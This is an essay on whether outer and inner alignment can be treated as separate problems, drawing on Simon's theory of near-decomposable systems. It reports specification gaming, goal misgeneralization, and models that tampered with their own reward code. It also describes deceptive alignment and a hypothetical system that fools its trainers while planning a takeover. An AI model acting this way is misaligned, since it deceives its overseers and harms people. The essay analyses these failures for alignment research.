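# Near-decomposability and whether inner and outer alignment can be solved separately

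## The two alignment problems and what solving them separately would mean

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend. Many researchers divide it into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want. Inner alignment means getting the trained model to pursue that objective, rather than another one that happened to fit the training data. The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), and versions of the division now appear in textbooks and company safety plans.

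Dividing alignment into outer and inner problems suggests that separate teams could work on them. If the two problems barely affect each other, one team can design objectives while another studies what models learn from them, and a developer can combine the results at the end. But a good solution to one may stop being good when the other solution changes if the problems are strongly dependent on each other.

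### What happens in a training run

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour by hand. They start with a model, usually a neural network, which is a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They choose a training objective, a rule that scores the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and collecting points, the score is a reward that training increases. Elsewhere it is usually a loss, a measure of error that training reduces. Developers also need training data, such as text, images or video game levels, and a source of feedback to supply the scores. That source can be a program that reads points off a game, a person who rates answers, or a second neural network trained to predict such ratings.

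An optimizer, normally some form of gradient descent, connects these parts. It runs the model on a batch of data, works out which small changes to the parameters would have improved the score, and makes those changes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process as a search through possible policies (rules for choosing actions) for one that earns the most reward. People then deploy the model on new inputs, some of them unlike anything in the training data.

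Large language models typically go through this cycle more than once, first learning to predict text and then undergoing reinforcement learning with a reward derived from human ratings. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, focus on models trained this way and assume, for simplicity, that training stops before deployment. They do not think continued training would remove the difficulty, because the world keeps changing and the model's own behaviour changes the situations it encounters.

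Oversight is the process by which people or models judge outputs to produce training feedback. It can fail even on easy tasks. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which human raters were teaching a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the raters, so they rewarded it.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer one solution among several that fit the training data equally well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, formally describe two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, that both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one the optimizer reaches depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in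 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect that the model will often learn a stand-in for the intended goal that is easier to learn because it uses simpler features or gives reward more often along the way.

### The 2019 definitions

Hubinger and colleagues begin by distinguishing what a system is good for from what it aims at. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap holds water in, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search, though the human who designed it is one.

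Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through parameter settings. The model it produces may or may not be one. If it is, there are two optimizers, which the paper names separately. The base optimizer is the training algorithm, and its base objective (the training objective) is the reward or loss that the developers chose. The mesa-optimizer is the learned model, and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses in its own search. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta". Nobody writes down the mesa-objective; training happens to find it, and the evidence in its favour is that it did well on the training data.

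The paper illustrates this with biological evolution, while cautioning that the analogy is loose. Evolution selects organisms, roughly, for passing on their genes. It produced human brains that plan and search, but people mostly pursue food, love or status, and some decide not to have children. Their objectives differ from the one that shaped their brains.

Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The problems are called outer and inner because the first gap is between the machine learning system and the people outside it, while the second is entirely within the system.

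A toy case in the paper shows how the inner gap can stay hidden. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would give the same scores on these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either. The paper calls a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its objective keeps agreeing with the base objective in new settings, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on past training data.

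Hubinger and colleagues write that solving inner alignment might not be necessary, because developers might find a way to stop mesa-optimizers from arising. A safe mesa-optimizer requires some solution to both inner and outer alignment only if developers cannot reliably prevent mesa-optimizers. If prevention worked, there would be no inner problem to separate from the outer one. But prevention would not necessarily rule out the corresponding failure as Shah and colleagues define it. Their definition depends only on behaviour, so a model that contains no search and represents no goal could still competently pursue the wrong outcome.

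### A boat and a coin

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, and still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

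This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the training objective in a way the designers did not want. The optimization itself worked. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Unless shaping rewards satisfy a particular mathematical condition, they can change which behaviour earns the most reward, and here that behaviour became circling.

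Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game with a correct reward. The agent earned points only for reaching a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training feedback was correct. Shah and colleagues contrast this with an agent that gets stuck near the edge of the map when they flip its view upside down. That agent has lost its abilities and isn't pursuing any particular goal.

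The two failures have to be detected and fixed in different ways. Someone watching the boat during training could have seen the problem without changing the game. The coin agent would have looked perfect in training, and only a level with the coin elsewhere could have exposed its problem. A better reward would have helped the boat, whereas the coin agent already had the right reward and needed different data or a different inductive bias.

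Bengio and colleagues treat misspecified goals as a failure of outer alignment and relate misgeneralized goals to failures of inner alignment. They add that both can occur in the same system and that either is enough to produce a misaligned agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses almost the same pair, which it calls goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, to explain to policymakers how misalignment arises.

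### Four ways of working on two problems

People can work on two problems in parallel without communicating, in a fixed order, by alternating between them, or jointly. Which approach makes sense depends on coupling, the degree to which work on one problem changes the state or the best solution of the other.

A toy calculation makes the differences exact. Let x be the distance between the current training objective and the one that would be best overall. Let y be the same distance for the measures against misgeneralization, such as the choice of training data. Suppose one team tunes the objective as well as it can while the measures are off by y, and the objective ends up off by p times y. Another team tunes the measures as well as it can while the objective is off by x, and the measures end up off by q times x. Then p is the coupling from the measures to the objective, and q is the coupling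 from the objective to the measures.

When the teams work in parallel, each tunes against the other's starting position and never readjusts. If p and q are 0.1, each team is left with a tenth of the other's original error, which may be tolerable. If they are 0.9, each is left with nine-tenths of it, and most of the effort is wasted.

Finding the objective first can succeed even when q is large, provided p is zero. The first team then finds the right objective regardless of the state of the second team's work, and the second team tunes against an objective that is already correct. This is one-way dependence, because only the second problem depends on the other.

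Alternating between the two problems can work even when each depends on the other, but it may take many rounds. A developer adjusts the reward, retrains the model, tests it in unfamiliar situations, changes the data, and then returns to the reward. Each round multiplies the remaining error by p times q. If p and q are both 0.1, one round leaves 1 percent of the error. If both are 0.9, one round leaves 81 percent, and it takes 22 rounds to get below 1 percent. If the product is 1 or more, the process does not converge.

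Joint work varies both things at once, so it does not depend on p and q being small, but it takes more training runs. Testing ten candidate objectives and ten training sets separately takes 20 runs, while testing every pairing takes 100. Real training is not linear, and nobody knows the best overall setting in advance, so the arithmetic only illustrates the assumptions behind each approach.

Writers on alignment seldom say which arrangement they have in mind, but their wording often implies one. *AI Deception* (2025) introduces inner alignment by asking how to ensure that a model pursues the intended objective even if the reward is perfectly specified. The phrase is a harmless way to isolate one failure, but taken as a plan, it puts outer alignment first and assumes that the finished reward will need no changes while people work on the rest. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) instead treats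 alignment as one problem. It defines alignment as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, and proposes training on a family of proxies, each with its own loss function, data distribution and threshold for acceptable loss. The test is then performance on proxies held back from training, which depends on both specification and generalization.

### A checklist and a claim about structure

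The statement that alignment has an outer and an inner part can mean two things. It can mean that the two parts make a useful list of things to check, or that the two problems are weakly connected, so that work on one leaves the other nearly unchanged. The first claim doesn't depend on the second. For example, a mechanic should check both a car's brakes and its tyres, even though stopping distance depends on the two together and new brakes do little to shorten it if the tyres are bald.

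The division is useful as a checklist. An auditor who examined only the reward would have passed the coin agent, and one who tested only for unexpected behaviour in new levels might never have asked whether the boat's score measured racing. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defends the division on the practical ground that solutions to specification problems tend to look very different from solutions to generalization problems. It adds in the same passage that in reality the two "often interact and amplify each other". Listing the problems separately is consistent with their interacting, so a reader cannot infer from separate chapters or research teams that the problems are separate.

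Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also names specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two possible sources of misalignment, but cautions that faulty training inputs and flawed model cognition "may not be clearly separable". It reports a case that involves both. Models trained in environments that offered chances for minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their own reward. A fault in the reward taught the models the minor gaming, which then generalized to tampering. The case shows that the two failures can combine, but because the tampering was only occasional, it gives little idea of how strongly they do so in general.

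Even if the two problems interact, that does not settle how to divide the work. According to the same plan, deceptive alignment, in which a model knowingly hides a long-term goal of its own, requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and a rise in capability together. If that is right, the failures do combine, but removing any one of them would prevent deceptive alignment. Separate teams could work well despite that kind of interaction, but they would have trouble if one team's fix changed the problem the other was trying to solve.

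Ngo and colleagues describe one way this could happen. If supervisors regularly give rewards based on false beliefs, a model may learn the goal of being convincing, because that is rewarded more than telling the truth. The outer error then determines which inner goal the model learns. The two problems could still be solved in a fixed order, by correcting the reward first and then dealing with any remaining misgeneralization. But they also argue that reward hacking would be much harder to prevent in a model that can reason about the flaws in its own feedback. A reward good enough for one model could then fail for another, so each problem would depend on the other. This second argument is largely a forecast about more capable systems.

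The checklist can therefore be kept, but the structural claim needs its own evidence, which means changing either the choice of training objective or the goals that models learn from it and observing the effect on the other. The question is how strongly, and in which direction, the two depend on each other in actual training runs, and which of the four ways of working that dependence allows.

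## Near-decomposability: when parts can be treated almost alone

Two problems can affect each other a little and still be worth solving separately, so deciding whether to separate them requires a standard for how weak the connection has to be. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence research, developed one for systems in general. A system is nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are far stronger than interactions between them.

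Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, introduced the idea with gases. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are negligible compared with the forces that hold each molecule together, so a physicist can treat each molecule as if it were alone. As the gas gets denser, the forces between molecules begin to matter. For a while, ignoring them still works as a first approximation, but including them as weak forces is more accurate. Simon's theory is about this middle range, where the interactions between parts are weak but not negligible.

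### Simon's building

His main example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Walls that insulate well, but not perfectly, divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, temperatures vary widely within and between rooms. After several hours, the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

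Simon describes this exactly by giving each pair of cubicles a coefficient, the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. The coefficient is zero for two cubicles with no common wall, large for neighbours in the same room, and small for neighbours on either side of a room wall. Together the coefficients form a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each cubicle. If the cubicles of each room are listed together, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and the entries outside the blocks are at most some small number ε. Simon calls a matrix of this form nearly decomposable. If ε were zero, the matrix would be completely decomposable, and the rooms would have no effect on one another.

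Simon concludes that each part of such a system behaves in the short run approximately as it would if the other parts did not exist, and that in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. Once the temperature has evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. If two research problems were related like this, each team would need an occasional summary of the other's progress but could ignore the details.

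### Two rooms in numbers

The smallest building that shows the effect has two rooms with two cubicles each. The temperatures are a₁ and a₂ in one room and b₁ and b₂ in the other. The coefficient is 1 between cubicles in the same room and ε between cubicles in different rooms.

| | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | – | 1 | ε | ε |
| **a₂** | 1 | – | ε | ε |
| **b₁** | ε | ε | – | 1 |
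| **b₂** | ε | ε | 1 | – |

The temperature a₁ then changes at the rate

(a₂ − a₁) + ε(b₁ − a₁) + ε(b₂ − a₁),

and the other three temperatures follow the same pattern. Subtracting the equation for a₂ from the equation for a₁ removes b₁ and b₂, and shows that the difference within the room decays at the rate 2 + 2ε. Averaging the two equations for each room removes the flow between its cubicles, and shows that the difference between the room averages decays at the rate 4ε.

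| ε | Decay rate within a room | Decay rate between rooms | Time to lose 99% of the difference within a room | Time to lose 99% of the difference between rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 2.3 | 115 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

At ε = 0.01 the two rates differ about fiftyfold. Suppose the first room's cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees and the second room's at 20 and 10. If we ignore the second room, we predict that the first settles at 25 degrees. This is nearly right, because the first room's average is still 24.6 degrees when its cubicles have lost 99 percent of their difference. At ε = 0.5, by the time the cubicles have evened out that much, the average has already fallen to 20.2 degrees, almost the final temperature of the whole building. The first room never settles separately from the second here, so the prediction never holds.

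In this example, the first room depends on the second only in an aggregate way. The equation for a₁ includes the second room's temperatures only as the sum b₁ + b₂, so the first room warms or cools the same way whether the cubicles next door are at 20 and 10 degrees or both at 15. This holds exactly because every pair of cubicles in different rooms has the same coefficient. In Simon's building, where only some cubicles touch the wall, it holds approximately once the temperatures within each room have evened out.

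### The Simon–Ando theorem and its conditions

Ando and Simon (1961) had already proved the general result in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves like the sum of two simpler systems, a set of independent parts and an aggregate system with one variable for each part. Separating the two also separates the short run from the long run, and economists can then justify studying one market while ignoring its weak links to others.

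Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, restates the result as two theorems. In the short run, treating the parts as independent can meet any standard of accuracy short of perfection, provided the links between them are weak enough, even if they are not zero. In the long run, after the weak links have had time to act, the variables inside each part keep approximately the same ratios to one another as if those links had never existed. The long-run theorem is more useful for dividing work, because what someone learns about the inside of a part stays roughly valid after the other parts have affected it.

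The process has four stages. First, each part moves towards its own internal balance, and second, it reaches it. Third, the whole system moves towards an overall balance while each part roughly keeps its internal one, and fourth, the whole system settles. In the two-room example, reducing ε hardly changes how long the cubicles within a room take to even out, but the time the rooms take to even out with each other grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The approximation works after the cubicles in each room have evened out and before the rooms have.

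The same theorem holds for probabilities. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) considers a random process whose states fall into two groups, with movement within a group much more likely than movement between groups. For example, a visitor might wander among the cubicles with a 1 percent chance of changing rooms at each step. After a few steps, the visitor's likely position within a room no longer depends on the starting cubicle, but which room the visitor is likely to be in still depends on the starting room. That influence takes about 228 steps to fall to 1 percent.

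For this case, Courtois measures the cohesiveness of a group, the long-run chance that a process already in the group will stay there at the next step. For the visitor's rooms it is 0.99. The approximation requires every group's cohesiveness to be close to 1.

Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, write the matrix of a nearly decomposable system as P = P* + εC, where P* has no links between parts and C contains the pattern of weak links. Besides a small ε, they require the slowest process in each part to be slower than every process that is not the slowest in its own part, because the aggregate variables represent these slow processes. The quality of the approximation depends on both ε and how far apart the speeds of the two groups are.

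In their example, four species live in two pairs, and the coefficients between the pairs are at most 0.003. The fast processes within the pairs decay at rates of about 50 and 47, and the slow ones at about 0.6 and 2.6, so two variables, one for each pair, can replace the original four.

The condition can fail even if ε stays at 0.01. Suppose a thick partition in the second room of the two-room building lowers the coefficient between its cubicles from 1 to 0.01. The difference between those cubicles then decays at the rate 0.04, the same rate as the difference between the rooms. The second room is no longer a part in any useful sense, because its cubicles are linked to each other no more strongly than to those in the first room. Similarly, if inner alignment turned out to be a loose collection of unrelated difficulties, weak links to outer alignment would not by themselves make it one problem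 that a team could solve.

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how accurate the approximation is. The error depends on the largest coupling between the parts, ε. It also depends on each part's conditioning, meaning how much a small change in its coefficients changes its behaviour, and on how far each part is from splitting into smaller parts. Two systems with the same ε can therefore have errors of different sizes, so a developer who knew that two problems were weakly connected would still have to ask how sensitive each one was. If a tiny change in the reward could greatly change what a model learns, even a weak link to the reward would be enough to cause trouble.

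The 1971 report also describes an engineering use. Courtois studied computers that run several programs at once, with fast memory at one level and slower memory at the next. Where the levels were nearly decomposable, designers could estimate how one level would perform before the rest of the machine existed, and base further decisions on the estimate. If outer and inner alignment were weakly connected, developers could likewise judge a training objective before they knew what any particular model would learn from it.

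### When influence runs one way

Many influences are stronger in one direction than the other, unlike heat flowing through a wall. *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* (Fisher and Ando, 1962) discusses the common practice of studying some variables while taking others as given. An economist may study one country with little regard for the rest of the world, and whole academic disciplines take as given what other disciplines study. The practice goes wrong if the variables taken as given respond to the ones under study, or if variables assumed to have no effect do have one.

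Ando and Fisher extended the Simon–Ando theorem to cover influence that runs mainly in one direction. As Courtois explains, their matrix needs small entries on only one side of the diagonal blocks, and the entries on the other side can be any size. In the short run, an analyst can ignore the weak feedback and treat the influence as purely one-way. The feedback still matters in the long run, but the analyst can represent it with one aggregate variable for each part.

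Ando and Fisher call this one-sided case "nearly decomposable", which can confuse readers of Simon, who used that term in 1962 for matrices with small entries on both sides. Ando and Fisher call those matrices "nearly completely decomposable". "One-way dependence" is a clearer name for the one-sided case.

One of Fisher and Ando's examples is a numbered series of arms races. Governments in each race respond to one another's weapons, and at least one of them also responds to the weapons in a lower-numbered race. Higher-numbered races affect lower-numbered ones only weakly, so an analyst can study the races in order, starting with the lowest-numbered.

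We can see the same thing in the two rooms. Suppose a fan makes the second room's temperature move towards the first's at a rate of 0.5, while the first moves towards the second's at a rate of only 0.01. If the rooms start at average temperatures of 25 and 15 degrees, both end at about 24.8. Ignoring the second room and predicting that the first will stay at 25 degrees gives an error of 0.2 degrees, while ignoring the first and predicting that the second will stay at 15 gives an error of almost 10.

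There are therefore four cases. In the table, p is again the coupling from the second problem to the first, and q is the coupling from the first to the second.

| Dependence | Size of p and q | What someone can work out separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both zero | Each problem, exactly |
| One-way | p zero or very small, q of any size | The first problem alone, and the second once the first has an answer |
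| Weak two-way | Both small | Each problem approximately, with a summary of the other for the long run |
| Strong two-way | Both large | Neither |

### From systems to problems

The theorem concerns systems that change over time, whereas alignment is a pair of problems to solve. Simon connects such systems to problem solving with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who can only try complete combinations would need to test about half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time without returning to earlier ones. This takes about 50 trials per dial, or 500 altogether.

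The dials move independently in both safes, but the feedback differs. With the sound safe, the burglar learns only whether the whole combination is right, while the defective safe's clicks let him check each dial separately. Two problems can be mechanically independent and still be hard to solve separately if the only available test depends on both. Observing a trained model misbehave is often such a test, since the fault could lie in the reward or in what the model learned from it. The experiment with the moved coin was more like the defective safe, because the researchers knew that the reward was correct, so the agent's failure could only be a failure of generalization.

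In an intermediate case, the dials come in pairs, and a pair clicks only when both of its dials are right. The burglar then needs about 5,000 trials for each of the five pairs, or 25,000 in all. That is fifty times as many as with independent clicks, but still far fewer than the sound safe requires. With one-way dependence, each dial clicks only after all the dials to its left are right. Someone working from left to right still needs only 500 trials, but ten burglars with a dial each could not share the work, because nine of them would have to wait.

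Most real problems have better and worse answers rather than one right combination, and a cost function is a closer model of them. Let x and y be the amounts of effort on two problems, and suppose the aim is to make

x²/2 + y²/2 + cxy − x − y

as small as possible. The terms −x and −y are the benefits of effort, the squared terms are its rising costs, and cxy is the interaction between the two. The number c, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how strongly they interact.

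If two teams ignore the interaction, each minimises its own part by choosing 1. The total cost is then c − 1, an improvement of 1 − c over making no effort. If they take the interaction into account, the best choice is x = y = 1/(1 + c), which gives an improvement of 1/(1 + c). The separate teams therefore achieve (1 − c)(1 + c) = 1 − c² of the possible improvement and lose the remaining share, c².

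The loss grows with the square of c, from 1 percent at c = 0.1 to 81 percent at c = 0.9. When the interaction is moderate, separate teams still get most of the attainable gain (91 percent at c = 0.3 and 75 percent at c = 0.5). So evidence that two problems interact is a weak argument for merging the work on them, unless it also shows that the interaction is large.

The share lost does not depend on the sign of c, but the direction of the error does. When c is positive, the two efforts partly duplicate each other, so teams that ignore the interaction do too much. At c = 0.9, each team chooses 1 when the best choice is about 0.53. When c is negative, the efforts reinforce each other, so the teams do too little. At c = −0.9, each team still chooses 1, but the best choice is 10.

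The teams can also take turns, each choosing its best response to the other's latest choice. The first sets x to 1 − cy, then the second sets y to 1 − cx. Each round multiplies the remaining error by c², so the teams need as many rounds as in the earlier toy calculation with p = q = c.

With a single cost function, the dependence is never purely one-way, because the term cxy affects the best choice of both x and y. It can still be very lopsided if the function penalizes errors in x much more heavily than errors in y. If 50x² replaces x²/2 and c is 1, a one-unit change in y moves the best x by only 0.01, while a one-unit change in x moves the best y by a full unit. Solving for x first and y second then leaves 1 percent of the original error in y. The dependence would be strictly one-way only if x had its own test that did not involve y.

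### Reasons to doubt that a system decomposes

Simon calls near-decomposability "a rather strong property" for a matrix. Vanishingly few of all imaginable systems have it, and the stricter the standard of approximation, the fewer there are. But he thinks it is common in nature, and explains why with a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and both have to stop whenever the telephone rings. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces when he puts them down. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts each, so he loses only a little work. Simon calculates that if there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Systems are therefore unlikely to have time to form unless they are built from stable pieces.

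That argument gives little support to dividing alignment into outer and inner problems, because the two did not form independently and then join together. Researchers drew the line between them while analysing a single training process. Simon also mentions that so many known systems may be decomposable because people fail to notice or understand the ones that are not. A division that makes a subject easier to think about could be popular for that reason alone.

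Simon also describes an exception. In an economy, most prices and quantities depend strongly on only a few others, and the flows of materials between industries are nearly decomposable. But consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy, so Simon has to modify his account to include it. A component like this can connect parts that hardly affect each other directly. In alignment, shared training choices might play this role, since a decision about the reward, the data or the oversight can change both what developers specify and how the model generalizes. If so, considering only how the two problems affect each other directly could make them seem more separate than they are.

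It is sometimes easy to decide where weak links end and strong ones begin. Simon gives an example from chemistry, where the covalent bonds within molecules typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10. A threshold anywhere in that gap picks out the molecules as the parts. Most systems are harder to divide. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, observes that the matrices of real systems usually lack the clear blocks of Simon's building. Yang sorts the links by order of magnitude before looking for parts, but uses knowledge of the field and the accuracy the problem requires to set the boundaries between magnitudes. Two careful analysts with different purposes could therefore divide the same system differently.

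Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, objects that brain researchers have taken near-decomposability for granted. In this view, systems range from those that are simply the sum of their parts to those so integrated that no division works. Schierwagen places brains at the integrated end, citing the biologist Richard Levins, who argued that when parts have evolved together it may not even be clear what the parts are. Neuroscientists had hoped to find a standard circuit, repeated across the cortex, that computes one basic function. They found no such circuit, and found instead that one function can be spread over many regions and one region can serve several functions.

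Schierwagen's conclusion that taking the brain apart to understand it must fail goes further than the evidence, because the absence of one proposed kind of part does not rule out every other kind. But the mismatch between functions and structures is also a difficulty for alignment. "Outer" and "inner" name two jobs, which separate parts of the training process may not carry out. A single training example can help show what the designers want and also affect which goal the model learns.

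Robotics engineers traditionally built one module to interpret camera images and another to control movement. Levine and colleagues trained a robot's vision and control together, end to end, and got better results than with strictly separate modules. Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues warn in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) against concluding that modules are a bad idea in general. The jointly trained system might have fitted its training cases too closely, the engineers might have divided the original problem badly, or even a correct division might have excluded the best solution.

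Sünderhauf and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which Jonschkowski and colleagues kept a standard estimation algorithm for tracking a quadcopter's position but used training to learn the models of motion and sensing inside it. This preserved the division while letting the learned models adapt to the algorithm around them. The parts of a divided problem therefore don't all have to be finished before they are combined.

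Another limit, noted by Fisher and Ando, is that the theorems were known to hold only for linear relations, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. Fisher obtained similar results for one class of nonlinear economic systems in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (1963). Training a neural network is nonlinear in a different way. A small change in the data may have almost no effect on what a model learns, or may switch it from one goal to another. The theorems do not cover such jumps, and a coupling that looks weak for small changes could be strong for larger ones.

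### What alignment would have to supply

Writers on alignment disagree about how cleanly the outer and inner problems separate, but none appears to have formally applied Simon's theory to them. Using it here remains an analogy until someone specifies the variables and time scales. Simon was also careful about extending his ideas to new fields, writing that they might have relevance there but that "application would be too strong a term".

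The variables would have to measure the state of each problem. For outer alignment, one candidate is how often the training objective ranks two outputs in the same order as the designers would. For inner alignment, it could be how often the model pursues that objective in unfamiliar situations. An experimenter could then change one variable and see how far the best choice for the other moved. Both p and q would depend on the units, since measuring one problem on a scale twice as fine doubles one of them and halves the other. Their product stays the same and also determines how quickly working on the problems in turn converges, so it is a better guide to how tightly the two problems are connected.

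The choice of variables can even decide whether any coupling exists. In the cost function above, x and y interact strongly at c = 0.9. Rewrite the same function in terms of their sum, u = x + y, and their difference, v = x − y, and it becomes

(1 + c)u²/4 + (1 − c)v²/4 − u,

in which u and v do not interact at all, whatever the value of c. Simon makes the general point that how complex something is depends on how one describes it, and that simplifying it takes the right representation. Strong coupling between outer and inner alignment would therefore not prove that alignment is indivisible. It might only mean that researchers had drawn the line in the wrong place.

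Time scales are harder to carry over. During a training run, the model's parameters change at every step, while developers often keep the objective fixed until the run ends. This difference in speed does not make the connection weak, because the model can still respond strongly to its objective, much as the second room followed the first when the fan was on. The dependence is one-way only if what the model learns does not affect the choice of objective. It could affect that choice if developers revise the reward after seeing the results, or if the model's outputs mislead the people rating them.

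Testing for such feedback requires first deciding what counts as solving the outer problem. If the objective only has to match the designers' intentions, the trained model is irrelevant by definition, so the inner problem can depend on the outer one but not the reverse. If the objective also has to produce good behaviour in the model that learns from it, the two problems are connected by definition.

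## Fixing the definitions before judging the connection

Researchers use "outer" and "inner" for several different divisions of the alignment problem, and the connection between the two halves changes with the division.

### Two scenarios and an informal quiz

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Users describe what they want, the system writes the change, and human programmers check it. If the change is useful, they merge it and the system earns a reward. The programmers judge every pull request correctly throughout training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless lines of code that print text.

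A second scenario adds that the system noticed during training that it was being trained. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

More than ten full-time alignment researchers classified both scenarios in an informal quiz. A majority thought the first was a failure of outer alignment, and almost all thought the second was a failure of inner alignment. These answers are hard to reconcile, because the second scenario is just the first with more information. Anyone who is sure the second is an inner failure should think the first is either an inner failure or undecided.

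The answers could be consistent if the researchers thought the extra detail was unlikely. Someone who gives hidden planning a 1 percent chance can reasonably call the first scenario an outer failure and the second an inner one. But a system capable of building the farms could well have been planning something during training, so 1 percent seems low. The researchers may instead have followed the wording, since the first description is about the training process and the second is about what the model was thinking. Wording is a poor basis for classification, because most serious failures involve both a training process that produced a bad model and a bad model that did harm.

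The quiz was small, and the researchers soon changed their minds once they discussed it. The results are better evidence that quick judgments are unreliable than that researchers hold conflicting theories.

### Classification by objectives

We can classify a failure by comparing three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. An outer failure is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, and an inner failure is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives. This closely follows Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definitions, except that they looked for the third objective inside the model rather than in its behaviour.

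It is hard to decide what the pull-request system's design objective was. If it was the quality of the change, as judged by a programmer, then the farms violate it and the failure is inner. If it was the probability that a programmer merges the change, then the farms satisfy it and the failure is outer. Both objectives fit every reward given in training and differ only in situations that never came up there, such as a programmer merging a change under duress.

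The coin agent doesn't raise this problem, because a program calculates its reward and anyone can work out what reward the program would give in a level with the coin moved. *Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) starts with a test of this kind. Ngo applies the original reward function to a competent but undesirable policy in a new environment, and calls the failure outer if the policy gets a high reward and inner if it gets a low one. The test works when the new environment is similar to the old one or the reward is very general. After a large change, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward, and the distinction becomes less clear.

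*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* (2024) traces the ambiguity to narrow tasks. Its example is a question-answering system that kidnaps people and forces them to ask easy questions. A reward for correct answers looks complete if the task is only to answer questions, but incomplete if the system is general enough that kidnapping is among its options. The proposed solution is to decide in advance what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for. This settles which failures count as inner or outer misalignment, but it also means that the size of each problem depends on how we choose to divide those responsibilities.

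A more basic objection is that rewards never given in training have no effect on the model. In *Refactoring alignment attempt 2*, Demski points out that with current methods, only the loss function's behaviour on the training distribution can influence the result. Suppose the developers amend their written reward to subtract a million points for building farms, but no farm ever appears in training. The optimizer makes the same updates as before and produces the same model, but the model's failure now counts as inner rather than outer.

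### Classification by feedback

A definition based on feedback does not depend on what the rewards would be in unseen situations. A failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model generalized badly. This distinction matches the different repairs the boat and the coin agent needed.

Someone still has to decide what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, both pull-request scenarios are inner failures, because the programmers approved only useful changes. If it means rewarding good outputs produced for good reasons, the second scenario becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded useful changes that the system wrote to deceive them. The first scenario then can't be classified, because its description doesn't give the system's reasons.

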